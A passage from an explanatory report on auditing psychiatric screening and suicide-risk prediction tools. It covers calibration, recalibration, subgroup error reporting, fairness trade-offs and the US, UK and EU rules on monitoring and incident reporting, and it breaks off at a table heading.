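A change in base rate doesn't explain that result, because the share of students with anxiety scores above the cut-off was similar at the original university (6.0%) and the new one (5.4%). The model had already overstated risk at the original university. At the new one, a reported risk of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 6% or 7%.

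The Brier score can also stay the same when calibration improves. Ford, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Local adaptation and validation of a transdiagnostic risk calculator*, tested a London psychosis-prediction tool on patient records from Southeast England. With basic data such as age and diagnosis, the tool's calibration slope was 1.61. When the researchers added symptoms that software had extracted from clinicians' notes, the slope improved to 1.04. The Brier score was 0.05 both times.

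Van Calster and colleagues treat the calibration curve, with confidence intervals, as the main way to assess calibration. They also recommend reporting the AUROC, which measures how well the model separates people who have the outcome from those who don't, and a measure of whether using the model leads to better decisions. Calibration alone isn't enough, since a tool that gave everyone the base rate would have a perfect ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) but be useless for identifying who is at higher risk.

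### When the base rate changes

Suppose a company builds a depression screening tool at a psychiatric clinic where 20% of patients are depressed, then sells it to family doctors, who see depression in only 5% of their patients. Assume nothing else differs, so depressed patients give the same mix of answers in both places, and so do patients who are not depressed. What does a reported risk of 40% mean in the family practice?

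By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is depressed, given their answers, equal the base-rate odds multiplied by how many times more likely those answers are if the patient is depressed than if not.

1. At the clinic, the base-rate odds were 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.
2. A risk of 40% means odds of 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.667, so the patient's answers multiplied the odds by 0.667 ÷ 0.25 = 2.67.
3. In the family practice, the base-rate odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.0526.
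4. The same answers therefore give odds of 0.0526 × 2.67 = 0.140.
5. Converted back to a probability, that is 0.140 ÷ 1.140, or about 12%.

The same calculation works for any reported risk:

| Risk the tool reports | Real risk in the family practice |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 80% | 46% |

To correct the tool, the company multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.0526 ÷ 0.25 = 0.211. This is the same as adding the logarithm of 0.211, which is −1.558, to every logit. For the patient with a reported risk of 40%, the logit goes from −0.405 to −1.963, which is again a risk of 12%. This intercept correction shifts every patient's logit by the same amount, so the patients' order and the AUROC stay the same.

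Suppose the tool reports an average risk of 50% for depressed patients and 12.5% for the others, which gives the correct overall average of 20% at the clinic. Among 10,000 family-practice patients, it would predict 250 cases from the 500 who are depressed and about 1,188 from the 9,500 who are not, for a total of 1,438. The O:E in the family practice would therefore be 500 ÷ 1,438, or about 0.35, rather than 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25.

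When a tool moves to a new setting, more than the base rate usually changes. Depressed patients in family practice may have milder symptoms than those at a psychiatric clinic, which would make them harder to tell apart from other patients. The company therefore can't rely on the formula and needs outcome data from the new setting.

### Psychiatric models tested elsewhere or later

The OxSATS model, built from Swedish records, estimates the risk of suicide in the year after someone goes to hospital for self-harm. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues tested it on 16,130 people who had gone to an Oxford hospital, 106 of whom died by suicide within a year (*External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, 2026). Its c-index was 0.73, compared with 0.77 in Sweden, but its O:E was 0.57, meaning that it predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred.

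The model overestimated suicide risk in Oxford, where the suicide rate was lower than in the Swedish data, but that difference may not fully explain the error. The Oxford records lacked one of the model's 11 predictors, recent psychiatric medication, so the researchers used the Swedish average for everyone. The more medication use they assumed, the more the model overestimated risk.

After recalibration, the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) was 1.00. This is weak evidence that the correction works, because fitting a model to a group's death rate will make it match that rate, and the researchers don't describe testing the correction on a separate group of patients. They also warn that the model's original cut-offs no longer apply. A hospital that corrected the risks but kept the old cut-off would flag far fewer people.

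In *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026) tested two models, built in Sweden by one team, on patients in Finland. They tested one on 52,117 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and the other on 30,444 with bipolar disorder. The schizophrenia model had an intercept of −0.165, meaning the actual odds of suicide were about 15% lower than predicted, so the researchers corrected the intercept. The bipolar model showed no clear overall error and didn't need this correction. Capping the reported risk at 5% improved calibration for both models because the few higher predictions were unreliable.

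Calibration can also change over time within one country. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, built a score from a 2015 survey of US high-school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The score used answers about topics such as bullying, sleep and sadness to identify students who reported a suicide attempt in the past year. Its AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but its O:E was 0.83 in 2017, 0.92 in 2019, 1.02 in 2021 and 0.90 in 2023. The surveys were anonymous and asked about past attempts, so the results don't show how well the score would predict future attempts in a clinic.

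Older evidence from US health records is more reassuring, at least on average. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* covered visits by 1.8 million patients from 2014 to 2017 and described the models as well calibrated. Seyedsalehi and colleagues, reviewing what appears to be the same test, point out that the models for suicide deaths overestimated risk two- to four-fold among the 0.5% of visits with the highest predictions. A clinic would be most likely to act on these predictions.

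### An audit step by step

The family practice in the worked example could audit its depression screen as follows. The numbers are invented.

1. Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down which version of the tool and which patients the audit covers, what counts as depression, and how large an error will prompt action.
2. The tool has screened 10,000 patients and flagged 1,000. The auditor picks 300 flagged and 600 unflagged patients at random.
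3. Clinicians give all 900 a structured diagnostic interview within two weeks of the screen, without knowing what the tool reported. If the tool predicted a future event instead, the auditor would follow everyone for the whole prediction period.
4. The auditor chases patients who do not respond, and checks whether they differ from those who do.
5. The clinicians find depression in 96 of the flagged patients (32%) and 12 of the unflagged ones (2%). Scaled up, that is 320 of the 1,000 flagged patients and 180 of the 9,000 unflagged, or 500 in total.
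6. The tool's reported risks add up to 1,438, so the O:E is 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.43. The auditor also estimates the intercept and slope and plots the calibration curve.
7. The error is far beyond any sensible limit, so the maker recalibrates the tool, and the practice chooses a new cut-off.
8. The auditor repeats the check on new patients, because a correction always looks good on the patients used to make it.

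Checking the 600 unflagged patients is the expensive part of the audit, since nearly all of them turn out to be well. But without them, the auditor would count the 320 cases the tool flagged and not the 180 it missed, and so would not learn that the tool's sensitivity is only 64%. A tool can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group, so the sample may need extra patients from smaller groups.

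There is no agreed limit for acceptable error. Ma and colleagues suggest basing it on what people will do with the result and how many referrals a service can handle. In their analysis, they called the score closely calibrated if the intercept was within 0.10 of zero and the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10, but they stress that nobody has validated this rule clinically. An intercept of 0.10 would turn a 20% risk into about 22%. Few patients would notice that difference, but it could still move some across a cut-off.

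A significance test is a poor substitute for a limit on acceptable calibration error. Van Calster and colleagues warn that such a test can miss a serious error in a small study and detect a trivial one in a very large study.

### How much to change the model

The maker can correct the intercept alone, correct the intercept and slope, or refit the whole model, which needs much more data. To compare these options, Ma and colleagues gave each the same number of new survey records and tested it on students from other parts of the sample. They repeated this 50 times for each survey year.

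With 250 records, which included only about 19 to 27 suicide attempts, refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04. Correcting the intercept gave better ranking and a better Brier score than refitting in all 50 comparisons for each year. With 1,000 records, the intercept correction achieved close calibration in 76% to 88% of runs, and refitting did so in 22% to 70%. With 2,000 records, the intercept correction achieved it in at least 92% of runs.

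These numbers apply to one score whose slope had stayed close to 1. Changing only the intercept would not have fixed a worse slope or ranking. In the 2021 survey, the old score was already well calibrated, and updating it with small samples mainly added random error. An auditor should therefore check the tool regularly, but the maker should change it only when the check shows a problem.

### Missing diagnoses and prevented events

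Most services don't have 900 interviews available and will want to use their existing records, which can be very incomplete. Ford and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten patients in the Southeast England database had a coded psychiatric diagnosis, because staff generally entered codes only when they admitted someone to hospital. The researchers used software to find more diagnoses in clinicians' notes, but the software also makes errors. They also excluded 30% of the remaining patients because their age, gender or ethnicity was missing.

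Outcomes can also take a long time to observe, and their number can depend on how they are defined. A tool that predicts suicide within a year can't be fully audited until at least a year after the last prediction, and by then the maker may have replaced the model. In the Oxford study, the main analysis counted deaths of undetermined intent as suicides. Under other definitions of the outcome and of the starting episode, the O:E fell as low as 0.41.

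Records are especially misleading if only flagged patients get a proper assessment. The unflagged patients then have no diagnosis, and a careless auditor may count them all as healthy. In the family-practice example, this mistake would lower the O:E from 0.35 to 0.22 and make the sensitivity appear to be 100%.

Successful treatment may have made the VA's model look less accurate than it was, and it can also lead a maker to spoil an accurate tool. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that each of 100 patients has a 20% risk of a suicide attempt. Clinicians make safety plans with all of them and prevent five attempts, so 15 occur instead of 20. The O:E is 0.75, and the tool seems to overestimate risk. If the maker then lowers the estimate to 15%, similar patients may fall below the cut-off for a safety plan, and without the plans, attempts will rise again.

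The cleanest way to keep a tool's results from influencing care, and so the outcomes used to check them, is to run the tool for a while before showing clinicians its results. Once the tool is in use, hiding a high-risk result would be hard to justify, so the auditor has to record who received which care and try to allow for its effect. A screen for current depression largely avoids this problem if the interview follows within days, before treatment has had time to work.

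### When the outcome is rare

Even with complete records, an audit may not show whether a tool is well calibrated for suicide. If a tool predicts 20 suicides and 20 occur, the ratio of observed to expected suicides (O:E) is exactly 1. But chance alone could easily have produced a few more or fewer, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 1.5. The tool's predicted risks could be more than 50% too high or a third too low without the audit detecting the error.

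The auditor would need data on nearly 400 suicides to narrow the interval to about 10% either side of 1. About 34 in every 100,000 VA patients die by suicide each year. At that rate, the auditor would have to follow more than 1.1 million people for a year. The VA has enough patients, but most makers do not. The width of the interval therefore depends much more on the number of cases than on the number of people. Ma and colleagues had about 100 suicide attempts in 1,000 records, whereas 1,000 VA patients would probably include no suicides in a year.

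A maker can pool several years of data, but this may hide a recent change. It can also audit a more common outcome, such as suicide attempts, but good calibration for attempts does not guarantee it for deaths. In the US health-record models, the estimates for attempts were only slightly too high among high-risk patients, unlike those for deaths.

### Detecting drift between audits

Because diagnoses are slow and expensive, a maker can look for earlier signs of trouble by tracking the share of people the tool flags, the average reported risk, the answers or recordings that go into the tool, and the amount of missing data. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to audit sooner. Ma and colleagues recommend an audit with each new survey and after any change in the questions, coding, timing or collection method.

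These signals can't replace an audit, as the 2017 survey shows. Based on changes in students' answers, the 2015 score predicted that the rate of suicide attempts would rise by 0.4 percentage points. The rate fell by 1.2 points because the relationship between the answers and the attempts had also changed. A maker watching only the answers would have expected more attempts and might have thought the score's higher risk estimates were correct.

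### What calibration means for a chatbot

Calibration formulas need a probability, but a chatbot may output only "it sounds as though you could be depressed". FDA has described generative AI devices as giving "unbounded outputs", so two users with the same symptoms may also get different wording.

The maker can still check how often users are depressed when the chatbot suggests they might be. It could sort the chatbot's replies into categories such as "depression unlikely", "possible" and "likely", then interview a sample of users from each. If 45% of the interviewed users who received a "likely" reply are depressed, "likely" means about a 45% chance of depression for this product. The share should rise from one category to the next, and each category's share should stay similar after an update. If the share for "likely" fell to 30% after the maker switched to a new language model, the same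 reply would indicate a lower chance of depression than before. The sample should also include users to whom the chatbot never mentioned depression, because some of them will be depressed.

This shows whether the wording is informative and stable. To test whether it is calibrated, the maker must also state in advance what each category should mean, for example that "likely" covers risks of 50% to 80%. The 45% result would then fall just below that range. Users may understand "likely" differently, so the maker would also have to ask them what they take it to mean.

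A percentage that the chatbot gives when asked is also generated text, and it needs the same audit as any other prediction. Putting the same conversation through the chatbot 20 times and counting how often it suggests depression doesn't replace that audit, because the count measures only consistency, and the chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Do any rules ask for calibration?

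FDA came close to the subject of calibration audits in its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025). It asked which measures companies use for AI devices in real clinical use, where they get their data, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance declines. FDA noted that companies test many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and industry groups used it to oppose new monitoring rules.

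The FDA's request for input uses the word "performance" and never mentions calibration. It is neither draft nor final guidance, so it requires nothing of makers. A company could have answered every question without checking any predicted risk against outcomes. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's note, gave the example of an imaging company that might describe its use of sensitivity, specificity and false positive rates. A tool can have satisfactory results on all three measures and still report wrong probabilities.

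Under the binding rules on monitoring, the maker also largely decides what to measure. It could choose the O:E ratio and the calibration slope, and leaving them out would be hard to defend for a tool that reports a percentage. But the maker could also argue that measuring sensitivity is enough.

Research standards are more specific. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for studies of prediction models, covers calibration, and Lagerberg and colleagues followed it by reporting continuous calibration measures without a pass mark. Under PROBAST, a checklist for judging whether such studies are biased, studies rate worse if they don't assess calibration properly. Inadequate calibration assessment was a main reason Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated nearly all the suicide and self-harm studies at high risk of bias. Neither standard is law, and both apply to published studies, so a maker that publishes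 no studies can ignore them.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee official support. In England, NICE advises against using prediction tools to judge who will harm themselves again. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that NICE based this advice on a review of only two studies, and argue that some models have since performed well. One of the group, Seena Fazel, helped develop OxSATS and its sister tool for severe mental illness, so he is not a neutral judge. Even a well-calibrated tool is useful only if it improves what clinicians do, and auditing its percentages can't show whether it does.

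If the FDA used special controls to require calibration checks for a new type of screening tool, it would need to specify how calibration is measured, require diagnostic assessments of some patients the tool didn't flag, and set the level of error at which the maker must act.

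## Must errors be reported separately for different groups?

Neither US nor UK law gives makers a general duty to report error rates by sex, age or ethnicity, even though a tool can be well calibrated across all its users and still miss far more cases in one group than in another. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring this, but its rules for medical devices do not apply until August 2028.

| Rule | Force in December 2026 | Whom it covers | What it asks about groups |
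|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft, not binding | Device makers | Recommends results for subgroups |
| US model cards for health-record software | Binding until 28 December 2026 | Developers of certified software | Disclosure of validation and fairness information |
| US anti-discrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Binding | Health services with federal funding | No discrimination through a tool, but no duty to report error rates |
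| EU AI Act | Binding on devices from 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI | Performance for specific groups, where appropriate |

### FDA's unfinished guidance

In January 2025, FDA published a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, its main guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit. The draft recommends that makers test a device on data that represent its intended patients, and report results both overall and for subgroups such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. According to *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, FDA increasingly expects both practices. FDA can change the draft before finalizing it, and even the final version wouldn't be binding.

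FDA has been slow to finish the guidance. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, which is for documents that FDA publishes if it has the resources. The guidance is now a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The 2026 list also mentioned an unfinished document on clinical evidence for digital mental-health devices, but that document's title covers devices that treat people, not those that screen them.

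In the meantime, FDA reviewers can ask a maker for subgroup results when they assess its application. FDA could also require these results as a special control for a new type of device.

### The end of model cards

US hospitals rely on federally certified health-record software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool with certified software has had to give users a list of 31 facts about it, called a model card. These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's removal. Some of the facts concern demographic validation and fairness, but developers could mark certain results as unavailable, so a card did not always show whether a tool worked equally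 well for everyone.

On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, abolished the cards in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5, 2026). Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, and with it federal checks on how they monitored drift. Both changes take effect on 28 December.

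ONC went ahead with removing the model card requirement but scaled back other proposed cuts. *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (Covington, 2026) reports that ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. It removed only 14, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that FDA and the anti-discrimination rule already cover the safety of algorithms. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that estimate doesn't show how much the cards cost.

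Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not clinicians treating patients. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same 31 facts in their contracts. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small psychiatric clinic has less bargaining power.

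ONC's argument that other rules fill the gap is weak for psychiatric tools. Many decision-support tools that read health records fall outside FDA's device review. For those tools, the anti-discrimination rule is the main federal protection left, and hospitals need information from the developer to comply with it.

### What the anti-discrimination rule requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under it, *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The government interprets that term to include screening and risk-assessment tools and software that is a medical device, according to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. The regulation has three parts:

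1. A health service must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of a tool.
2. It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics.
3. For each such tool, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties depend on a tool's inputs, not on how its errors differ between groups. If a suicide model uses race as a variable, the hospital has to look into it. If a voice tool receives only a recording, neither duty clearly applies, even if the tool misses twice as many depressed men as women. The general ban still covers the voice tool, but a hospital that never measures the tool's errors is unlikely to find a violation.

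The rule applies to the hospital or clinic, and generally not to the company that made the tool. It also doesn't cover a consumer app whose maker receives no federal health funding, and it doesn't require anyone to publish an error rate.

The regulation has remained largely intact over the past two years. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule that treated discrimination by gender identity as sex discrimination. In June 2026, the government announced it would not enforce those parts, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. The section on decision-support tools does not mention gender identity, and its ban on sex discrimination remains. But if a tool assesses a transgender patient badly, the patient now has a weaker claim under federal rules.

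### The EU's stronger duty

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, and to look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. Article 15 requires the system's instructions to state its accuracy, and Article 13 requires them to describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The technical file, which authorities can inspect, must also cover accuracy for specific groups.

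These provisions are binding, but they leave the provider a lot of choice. The Act does not list the groups, specify an accuracy measure or set a maximum gap between them. A provider could report accuracy for men and women but not for older people, or give a single percentage that does not separate missed cases from false alarms. Regulators and technical standards may narrow these choices before 2028.

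UK device law requires evidence that covers a tool's intended patients, but does not require separate results for each group. The Equality Act 2010 also requires public bodies, including NHS services, to consider how their decisions affect people with characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. An NHS trust would therefore have good reason to ask for subgroup results before buying a screening tool.

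### Evidence of unequal errors

The best-known evidence comes from suicide prediction. In *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide After Mental Health Visits*, Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021) built two models to estimate the risk of suicide in the 90 days after an outpatient visit. They had data on nearly 14 million visits by 1.4 million patients in seven US health systems, and used part of it to build the models and the rest to test them.

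When the simpler model flagged the 10% of visits with the highest predicted risk, it identified 62% of the visits by White patients that preceded a suicide, but only 10% of those by Black patients. For the second model, the figures were 53% and 7%. Visits by White patients made up about two-thirds of all visits followed by suicide, so a single overall figure would mostly have reflected how well the models worked for White patients.

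The 10% is imprecise because only 65 visits by Black patients in the dataset preceded a suicide. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 23%. Even the top of that range is far below the lowest plausible figure for White patients, 59%, so chance does not explain the gap. The result shows that a model can perform respectably overall and still fail for one group. These models are several years old, though, and today's tools may not have gaps of the same size.

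Researchers have found similar problems with models that analyse language. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared the Facebook posts of 868 Black and White Americans who had answered a depression questionnaire. White participants with more severe depression used words such as "I" and "me" more often, but Black participants with more severe depression did not. Models that predicted depression from the posts worked less well for Black participants, even when trained only on posts by Black people. Collecting more data from an underserved group may therefore not be enough if the tool relies on the wrong signs.

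Kintsugi's voice software missed a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals Consistent With Moderate to Severe Depression* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's results on speech from 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada with their scores on the PHQ-9 questionnaire. Overall sensitivity was 71%, but the software found about 74% of the depressed women and 59% of the depressed men. Specificity was higher for men, at about 84%, than for women, at about 69%. A plausible explanation is that the software gave men lower scores, so a cut-off that suited women was too strict for men.

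Studies of large language models have less clear results. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on eight sets of mental-health text, adding details such as the writer's gender or race. GPT-4 had the best balance of accuracy and fairness, although a smaller model trained on mental-health text sometimes did better. Instructing the models to be fair reduced the bias.

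Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, gave four language models ten psychiatric cases, with the patient's race left out, implied or stated. The diagnoses changed little, but the models often suggested worse treatment when the text stated or implied that the patient was African American. Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and companies have since replaced the models in both studies.

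Adding "this patient is Black" to a fixed description also tests only whether the model reacts to the label. It can't show whether the model recognises depression when people describe it differently, which is the problem Rai and colleagues found. So a maker needs to test its tool on real people from each group.

### Where the gaps come from

The simplest cause is a lack of data. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (Caragață, Hnatiuc and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies of tools that use signals such as heart rate and brain activity. Two-thirds had fewer than 100 participants, and only 23% reported a test on an independent group. If 20 of 100 participants are depressed and a minority group makes up a tenth of the sample, the developer may have data on only two depressed people from that group.

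Data quality can also differ between groups. A model based on health records has less information about someone who couldn't afford to see a doctor or avoided seeing one. Speech software may misinterpret an accent that was rare in its training data.

Unequal diagnosis in the past is a harder problem because it affects the answers that developers treat as correct. Olbert, Nagendra and Buck (2018) pooled US studies and found that Black patients had about 2.4 times the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis compared with White patients. If some of the Black patients diagnosed with schizophrenia actually had depression with psychotic symptoms, a model trained on their records would learn to repeat the mistake, and a test against the same records would count it as correct.

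Bad records can also make a fair tool look unfair. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who have depression. Clinicians have diagnosed 160 of the 200 in group A but only 100 in group B. In both groups, a tool flags 80% of the people with depression, whether or not they have a diagnosis, and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It therefore flags 240 people in each group, 160 of whom have depression.

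| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive predictive value | 67% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value according to the records | 53% | 33% |
| False-positive rate according to the records | 13% | 18% |

Two-thirds of the tool's flags in group B are recorded as false alarms, but half of those are depressed people whom clinicians had missed. If the maker raised the cut-off for group B in response, the tool would miss more depressed people in the group that clinicians already underdiagnose.

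To avoid this, the maker can pay for blind diagnostic interviews, as in a calibration audit. At least some of the interviewers should have experience of how each group describes distress. This doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Olbert and colleagues found that the racial gap in schizophrenia diagnosis persisted in studies that used structured interviews.

### Why a tool can't be equally fair in every way

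Even when the diagnoses a tool is tested against are perfect, its maker usually can't make every error rate equal across groups. Suppose a depression screen has a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 50% in two groups, but 20% of people in the first group are depressed and only 10% in the second. The screen would then wrongly flag 20% of the people without depression in the first group and about 9% in the second.

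| Per 1,000 people | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 200 | 100 |
| Depressed and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Not depressed | 800 | 900 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 160 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 9% |

A positive result is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of depressed people in each. But someone who isn't depressed is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm if they are in the first group.

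This follows from the definitions of the measures. Let π be the share of a group with the condition, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and v the positive predictive value.

1. The tool correctly flags a share πs of the group and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)f.
2. That makes the predictive value v = πs ÷ [πs + (1 − π)f].
3. The ratio of wrong flags to correct flags is therefore (1 − v) ÷ v = (1 − π)f ÷ πs.
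4. Solving for f gives f = s × [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v].

In the example, the last factor is 1, because v is 50%. The false-positive rate is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, in the first group and 0.8 × 0.111, or about 9%, in the second.

If a tool has the same sensitivity and positive predictive value in two groups but the condition is more common in one of them, its false positive rate must differ between the groups, unless it produces no false positives. Retraining the tool cannot remove this constraint. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) applies it to scores that predict whether offenders will commit another crime.

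The maker could equalise the false-positive rate instead. If the tool had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, its predictive value would still be 50% in the first group but only 31% in the second.

The most important measure depends on what happens to people after the result. If a flag leads only to a conversation with a nurse, missed cases do more harm than false alarms, so equal sensitivity across groups is a sensible aim. If a flag can lead to an unwanted police visit or a stay in hospital, false alarms matter much more. Makers should have to report all the measures, because the rules above don't specify which one to equalise and a maker can pick the one that makes its tool look fairest.

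A maker can also set a different cut-off for each group. Kintsugi could have lowered its cut-off for men, which would have found more men with depression but also raised more false alarms among men. But the adjusted version would use the patient's sex as an input, so under the US anti-discrimination rule a hospital would have to identify it and reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital might avoid that duty by using the unadjusted version, although it misses more men with depression.

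### How many cases a group needs

Suppose a study includes 50 depressed people aged over 65, and the tool finds 40 of them. The sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the tool might miss anywhere from one in nine to one in three depressed people in this age group.

Comparing two groups is even harder. If the tool finds 40 of 50 cases in one group and 35 of 50 in another, the gap is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points in favor of the second group to 27 points in favor of the first. A company that reported "no significant difference between groups" would be correct, but its study could easily have missed a serious difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between detection rates of 80% and 70%, the study would need about 300 cases in each group.

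Estimating sensitivity to within five points takes about 250 cases of depression. In a group where 10% of people are depressed, that means interviewing around 2,500 people. If the group makes up 5% of a clinic's patients, a study that took patients as they arrived would need almost 50,000 people. Recruiting extra people from small groups makes the study much smaller, because the maker interviews only the 2,500 it needs from that group.

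### What a useful report contains

A report should start by naming the groups and explaining why the maker chose them. The maker should choose them before seeing the results, because otherwise it can leave out the groups where its tool did badly. A maker that tests 20 groups can also expect about one to show a "significant" gap by chance. Age, sex, ethnicity and first language are relevant to most psychiatric tools. A voice tool also needs results for people with speech impairments, unless its intended-use statement excludes them.

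For each group, the report should give the number of people and the number of cases, with every error rate and its confidence interval. It should also explain how researchers decided who had the condition, and give the observed-to-expected ratio if the tool reports a risk. The figures below, for an invented depression screen, show why several columns are necessary:

| | Aged 18 to 64 | Aged 65 and over |
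|---|---|---|
| People who got a result | 1,000 | 300 |
| Depressed | 200 | 50 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80% (74% to 85%) | 64% (50% to 76%) |
| False-positive rate (95% interval) | 15% (13% to 18%) | 10% (7% to 14%) |
| Positive predictive value | 57% | 56% |
| Share of people who got no result | 3% | 14% |

The tool misses more than a third of the depressed older people to whom it gives a result, and it gives many others no result at all. The overall sensitivity of 77% doesn't reveal this problem. The predictive values are almost identical across groups, so a maker that reported only those could call the tool fair. A clinic that saw this table could interview all its older patients, whatever the tool's result. The maker should also say what it intends to do about the gap and when it will check again, because an update can help one group and harm another.

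### Privacy and sample size

Makers can object that subgroup reports require sensitive data. To report errors by ethnicity or disability, a company has to link these details about its users to their psychiatric results. People may reasonably not want a depression app to hold that information, and a table with very small groups could reveal someone's diagnosis.

A maker can report errors by group without collecting details such as ethnicity from every user. It can collect them in a separate study of volunteers, have a university or hospital hold the data, and withhold figures for groups so small that a reader could identify someone. The EU AI Act already allows providers to process sensitive data of this kind where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

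Leaving out people with missing data can also hide errors in a high-risk group. In the study by Coley and colleagues, patients with no recorded race or ethnicity had the highest suicide rate of any group, at 5.7 per 10,000 visits, compared with 2.7 for White patients. The simpler model caught only 27.5% of the visits that preceded their suicides. A report should include people with missing details as a separate group.

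The objection about sample size is stronger, because small groups give imprecise results that buyers may misread, and a start-up may not be able to afford thousands of interviews. But for a common condition such as depression, a maker can recruit more people from small groups or add cases over several years. FDA could also allow the maker to finish the study after release. A wide confidence interval is still useful to a clinic, because it shows that nobody yet knows how well the tool works for some of the clinic's patients.

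Some groups will never have enough suicides for a maker to estimate a tool's sensitivity for them. Even with 14 million visits, Coley and colleagues had only 21 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients that preceded a suicide. Combining small groups would make the results look neater but could hide the tool's failure in one of them. When a group has too few cases, the maker should report the number of deaths, state that it can't estimate sensitivity for that group, and tell clinicians not to treat a low score as reassurance.

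## Which incidents must be reported, and do the reports arrive?

Makers of medical devices in the United States, Great Britain and the European Union must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have contributed to. The usual deadline is 30 days in the United States and 15 days in Great Britain and the EU, and makers can't wait for proof that the product was at fault. But a screening tool can do serious harm by failing to flag someone who needs help, and the people who see that harm often don't know that a tool was involved. Evidence suggests many harms are never reported to a regulator.

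Like the monitoring duties, these apply only to medical devices, though some US states have separate reporting duties for companion chatbots.

### Triggers and deadlines

The US rule is 21 CFR Part 803. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a maker must report when information from any source "reasonably suggests" that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. It must then investigate the event and assess its cause. According to eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), a company becomes aware of an event when one of its employees has the information. An email to a customer-support worker about a suicide attempt can therefore start the reporting period.

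US hospitals must also report incidents within 10 working days, according to *21 CFR Part 803*, a summary by the software vendor SG Systems Global. The rule exempts doctors' offices, although family doctors do much of the screening for depression.

In Great Britain, *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024) make the manufacturer responsible for reporting incidents. EU device law sets the same deadlines and nearly the same criteria for which incidents must be reported.

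| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
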